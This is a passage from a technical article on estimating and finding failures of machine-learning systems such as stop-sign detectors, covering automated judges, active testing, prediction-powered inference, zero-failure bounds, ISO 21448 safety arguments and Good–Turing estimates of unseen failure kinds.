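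A tester can also check judges without labels by asking them about two opposite claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as "the car is nearer than the cyclist" and "the cyclist is nearer than the car". If two judges each accept both claims, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues used this method to calculate a minimum number of shared errors. The method misses cases in which both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, and those made up 22% to 95% of shared errors, depending on the models, the data and how the researchers interpreted the verdicts.

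A judge can also abstain. VLTest never counts an abstention as a confirmed failure, which protects precision. But the candidate then drops out of the results, so a team that cares about missed failures should send it to a person. Abstention also depends on the judge being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and VISOR's judges were nearly certain even when they were wrong.

The remaining option is for people to check a sample of the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include both rejected and confirmed candidates, and it should not be limited to cases where several judges disagree. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong about 29 of them, and a reviewer who saw only disagreements would have missed all 29. If reviewers work without seeing the judge's verdict, as the students did for VLTest, testers can also use the reviewers' answers to correct the judge's error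 rate statistically.

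## Allocating human labels and estimating what was missed

A company may be able to afford human labels for only 400 of a detector's 10,000 outputs. If people check the outputs most likely to be wrong, they will find many failures, but the company won't learn how often the detector fails overall. If they check a random sample instead, they can estimate the failure rate but will spend most of their time on correct outputs. With a detector that fails 4% of the time, a random sample of 400 contains only about 16 failures, which may be too few to reveal a pattern.

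### Choosing labels to find patterns

Slice discovery methods such as Domino need a correct label for every picture. Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, start with unlabelled pictures and choose which ones to send to an annotator. They link two pictures if each is among the other's nearest neighbours in the embedding space, and define a failure pattern as a linked group of at least ten misclassified pictures. The method works in rounds:

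1. Software estimates the probability that each unlabelled picture belongs to a failure pattern that nobody has confirmed yet.
2. It selects 25 pictures, balancing high probability against variety.
3. An annotator gives the correct labels, which show where the classifier was wrong.
4. Each error raises the estimates for similar pictures with similar predicted labels, and each correct answer lowers them.
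5. Once ten linked errors confirm a pattern, the software lowers the estimates around it, so that later labels go elsewhere.

The selection in step 2 uses a table of numbers, L, with a row and a column for every unlabelled picture:

L = ϑ × S + (1 − ϑ) × P

S contains the similarity between each pair of pictures. P has the probabilities from step 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The software looks for the 25 pictures whose part of L has the largest determinant. For two pictures, the determinant is the product of their diagonal entries minus the square of the entry they share, so two near-copies have a small determinant.

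Suppose pictures A and B each have a probability of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9, while picture C has a probability of 0.5 and a similarity to A of 0.1. With ϑ = 0, A and B score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and A and C score 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, so the software picks the two near-copies, which helps confirm a suspected pattern. With ϑ = 0.5, A and B score 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.45² = 0.61 and A and C score 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.05² = 0.67, so the software picks the more varied pair. With ϑ = 1, it ignores the probabilities and selects only for variety.

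Nguyen and Nguyen tested the method on 15 sets of about 6,000 pictures, of which the classifiers got 9% to 26% wrong. They compared it with random selection and with two active learning methods, which normally choose pictures for training a model.

| Method | Share labelled before the first pattern emerged | Patterns found after labelling 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 33% | 6% |
| ϑ = 0 (only confirms) | 11% | 33% |
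| ϑ = 0.25 | 11% | 28% |
| ϑ = 0.5 | 16% | 31% |
| ϑ = 0.75 | 17% | 24% |
| ϑ = 1 (only explores) | 36% | 7% |
| Active learning (BADGE) | 40% | 2% |
| Active learning (Coreset) | 44% | 2% |

The best balance depended on whether most errors belonged to patterns or were isolated. When most belonged to patterns, setting ϑ to 0.5 found 52% of the patterns, compared with 38% at ϑ = 0. When most were isolated, ϑ = 0 did better, with 29% found compared with 14% at ϑ = 0.5. A tester does not know in advance which kind of error will be more common.

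The comparison puts random selection at a disadvantage. A random 20% of the pictures includes, on average, only four members of a 20-picture pattern, and the rules require ten. A person might recognise the pattern from four, but the researchers used stored labels instead of a human annotator. They also defined the patterns with the same embeddings that guided the search. Those embeddings came from inside the tested classifier, so a black-box tester would need another source, such as CLIP.

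### Reweighting chosen examples

The failures a search finds don't show how often the system fails overall. If 200 of 400 selected pictures turn out to be failures, the 50% mostly reflects how the software selected them. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a plain average over selected items is biased for this reason. Pictures from a generator or simulator add another problem, because nobody knows how often a car would encounter such scenes on the road.

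Active testing, which *Active Testing* (2021) introduced, corrects the bias when software selects items from a fixed collection with known probabilities. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pictures look risky and 9,000 look safe. People label 200 random pictures from each group and find 60 failures among the risky ones and two among the safe ones. The raw failure rate is 62 / 400 = 15.5%. But each labelled risky picture represents five pictures and each safe one represents 45, so the estimate is:

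(60 × 5 + 2 × 45) / 10,000 = 3.9%

The 95% confidence interval is about 2.5% to 5.3%, compared with 2.0% to 5.8% for 400 random labels at the same failure rate. With the same number of labels, people also found 62 failures instead of about 16. The estimate is most sensitive to errors in the safe group, where one more failure would raise it by 0.45 percentage points.

Active testing usually picks one picture at a time and updates the probabilities as it goes. It multiplies the loss (a score for how wrong the model was) on the m-th pick by this weight, then averages the results:

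weight = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

Here N is the number of pictures, M is the number of labels, and q is the probability that the software would choose that picture. For the first of 400 picks from 10,000 pictures, the weight is 1 if every picture was equally likely to be chosen. The weight is 0.14 if the chosen picture was ten times as likely to be picked as it would have been with equal chances, and 1.96 if it was half as likely.

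Ideally, the probability of selecting a picture for labelling would be proportional to the tested model's loss on it. These losses are unknown before labelling, so a second model predicts them. If it predicts a low loss for a picture on which the tested model fails, that failure gets a large weight and can make the estimate inaccurate. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, found that random selection gave more accurate estimates than ordinary active testing on two collections of small photographs. They think the second model predicted the losses poorly. A tester should therefore compare active testing with random selection on data with known labels before relying on active testing.

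### Correcting an automatic judge

Prediction-powered inference, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines a cheap automatic judge with a small random sample that people have labelled:

estimate = judge's failure rate on all outputs − judge's average over-reporting on the sample

Suppose a judge reports failures in 5% of 10,000 outputs. People check 400 of these at random and find 16 failures, while the judge reported 20 in the same 400. The judge over-reported by 4 / 400, or 1 percentage point, so the corrected estimate of the overall failure rate is 5% − 1% = 4%.

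In this example, people's labels alone would also give 16 / 400 = 4%. The judge helps when the sample is unrepresentative. If the sample contained 24 reported failures and 20 real ones, people's labels alone would give 5%. The corrected estimate would still be 4%, because it accounts for the judge reporting failures more often in the sample than across all 10,000 outputs.

The remaining uncertainty depends on how often the judge and the people disagree, not just on the net difference. For example, the judge would over-report the failure rate by 1 point if it raised four false alarms and missed nothing, or if it raised 12 false alarms and missed eight failures.

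| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People's 400 labels alone | 4% | 2.1% to 5.9% |
| With the judge, 4 disagreements | 4% | 3.0% to 5.0% |
| With the judge, 20 disagreements | 4% | 1.8% to 6.2% |
| With the judge at 40% strength, 20 disagreements | 4% | 2.3% to 5.7% |

With 20 disagreements, adding the judge makes the estimate less certain than using people's labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by adjusting how much the judge counts, as in the last row. The general formula, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives it, is:

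estimate = λ × judge's rate on the other outputs + sample average of (human label − λ × judge's label)

A human label is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The judge has no influence on the estimate when λ = 0 and full influence when λ = 1. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased.

This guarantee requires a random sample that includes outputs the judge passed, because precision alone doesn't measure the failures the judge missed. The interval is also valid only if people's labels are correct, and it applies only to outputs like these 10,000. If the company recorded them in summer, they provide little evidence about failures in snow.

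Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine this correction with active testing. They subtract the part of each loss that can be predicted with little compute, then reweight only the remainder, so a badly chosen weight distorts the estimate less. On the two photograph collections, with up to 500 labels, their method was more accurate than random selection in all but one setting, where the two were about equal.

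### When a test finds no failures

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs will probably not appear in a sample of 400, or even 3,000. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that n random, independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, a tester sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

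A detector that misses one stop sign in a thousand would therefore still pass 3,000 tests in a row 5% of the time. In a car that encounters 20 stop signs a day, it would miss one every 50 days on average.

*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) lists problems that invalidate this kind of bound, including changing conditions, strongly dependent cases, selective filtering and unreported failures. Dependence is an obvious risk with video. A camera recording ten frames a second produces 3,000 frames in five minutes, but they may show only a handful of signs. The tests also have to resemble real use. Three thousand passes on clear days don't show how the system performs in snow, and passes during a search cover only the cases the search tried.

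### What a safety argument needs

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers dangers that arise when nothing in a vehicle has broken, such as emergency braking software mistaking a road sign for a vehicle and braking. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) describes the standard's goal as minimising the set of scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a company has to show that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones.

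Searching for failure patterns moves scenarios, such as stop signs in snow, from unknown to known. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that if some risk remains after repairs, the company also has to know how often the scenario occurs. If a car meets a snowy stop sign every 2,000 km and the detector misses 2% of them, it will miss one every 100,000 km. Both numbers have to come from representative data, because a search for the hardest snowy signs would overstate the miss rate.

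No search can show that unknown scenarios are rare enough, since its search space may leave them out. For this the standard recommends methods such as exploring real roads and long-term fleet testing. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain its example of emergency braking. The company first sets an acceptable rate of unnecessary braking, based on how often human drivers cause rear-end collisions. It then has to drive this distance without a single case:

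distance = −ln(α) / acceptable rate

Here α is the accepted chance that an unsafe system passes by luck. If α is 5% and the acceptable rate is one case per million kilometres, the distance is about 3 million km. This is the same calculation as for 3,000 passes, with kilometres in place of tests.

If unnecessary braking does occur, the test has failed, and the company may not keep driving until the average looks acceptable. Suppose it plans 3,000 tests to rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, sees one failure and continues to 4,744 tests, which would have been enough if it had decided in advance to allow one failure. This second chance raises the probability that a system with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% will pass from 5% to nearly 8%. A company that wants to check the results along the way has to choose a sequential test before it starts, because that kind of test accounts for the repeated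 checks.

If the company changes the system after a failure, it has to begin a new test, so it makes sense to search for failures first and leave the long random test until the search stops finding serious ones.

The distances become impractical for more highly automated cars. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce them and found that all had gaps or substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace driving on real roads. Birkemeyer and colleagues add that the standard offers no measure of how many hazardous scenarios exist or how likely they are, so companies have to estimate both themselves.

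### Estimating the kinds of failure nobody has found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey missed. If many species turned up only once, others probably did not turn up at all. The Good–Turing estimate turns this idea into a number:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / failures found

Suppose people label 1,000 random outputs, find 35 failures and sort them into 21 kinds. Twelve kinds appear once, five appear twice, three appear three times and one appears four times. The next failure then has a 12 / 35 = 34% chance of being a new kind. Since 3.5% of outputs are failures, about 1.2% of all outputs would show a new kind of failure.

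*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using this estimate to decide when to release software. The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it averaged 29.3%, compared with a true probability of 27.7%, but it was too low in 47% of runs, so a company that treated it as a guaranteed maximum would often have underestimated the risk.

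They also explain why the reports have to come from users. The same formula, applied to a search tool's failures, estimates the chance that the tool's next failure will be of a new kind. If the tool keeps returning to the same weakness, few kinds of failure will appear only once, so the estimate will be low even if users would soon encounter other kinds.

The result also depends on how people define a kind of failure. "Missed stop sign" might be one kind, or 50 kinds that differ in weather, distance and angle. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They divided 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity, which produced 78 conditions. With still finer divisions, they estimated that about 95% of real use fell into conditions with fewer than five examples. A tester has to check that two such estimates use the same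 categories before comparing them.

A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new kinds further testing will reveal. If t is the number of additional outputs divided by the number already labelled, then:

new kinds ≈ t × (kinds seen once) − t² × (kinds seen twice) + t³ × (kinds seen three times) − …

For another 1,000 outputs, t = 1 and the prediction is 12 − 5 + 3 − 1 = 9 new kinds. For another 3,000, t = 3 and the prediction is 36 − 45 + 81 − 81 = −9, which is impossible. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that the estimate works well up to t = 1 but can become unstable beyond it. The chance of meeting a new kind can be estimated more accurately than with Good–Turing. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a genetic algorithm to find an estimator for each sample, which reduced the mean squared error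 by about a fifth.

### When to stop labelling

For a team that only wants to find failures, the simplest rule is to stop when the next label is likely to cost more than it is worth. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStop*, rank pictures by the classifier's uncertainty and have people label the most uncertain first. They stop when the failure rate among the last 20 labels falls below this threshold:

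threshold = cost of a label / value of finding a failure

If a label costs $1 and a failure is worth $20, the threshold is 5%. The table compares this rule with others on 10,000 small photographs containing 1,196 failures. Net value is the value of the failures found minus the cost of the labels.

| Stop when | Pictures labelled | Failures found | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate in the last 20 labels is below 5% | 23.5% | 79.0% | $16,552 |
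| 50 labels in a row show no failure | 32.9% | 90.1% | $18,272 |
| 100 labels in a row show no failure | 56.1% | 98.8% | $18,015 |
| The upper confidence limit for the rate is below 5% | 60.3% | 99.0% | $17,647 |
| Every picture has a label | 100% | 100% | $13,920 |

The 5% rule stopped too early by its own standard. The table implies that the next 940 or so labels would have revealed about 133 failures, or 14%. The rule stopped early because it looked at only the last 20 labels. One failure in 20 is exactly 5%, so the rate falls below 5% only when those labels contain no failures, which can easily happen by chance. The small window also explains why thresholds from 1% to 5% all stopped at the same point, a result Shen and colleagues attribute to sharp drops in the failure rate.

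The rule also gives every failure the same value, so the hundredth missed sign in snow counts as much as the first failure of a new kind. If finding a critical failure were worth 10,000 labels, the threshold would be 0.01%, and a team would need about 30,000 random labels without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was no higher than that. A run without failures in a ranked list is weaker evidence, because the classifier's high-confidence errors come last.

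*Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) proposes a rule that can give serious failures more weight. Testers list the regions of the search space where the system might violate a requirement, and stop when this sum is small enough:

expected weight of what is still undiscovered = sum over all regions of w × (1 − q)ᵏ

Here w is the importance of a requirement, q is the chance that one random test lands in its region and k is the number of tests. For example, a region with w = 5 and q = 0.2% contributes 5 × 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.68 after 1,000 tests and 0.01 after 3,000. A weakness outside the listed regions contributes nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is.
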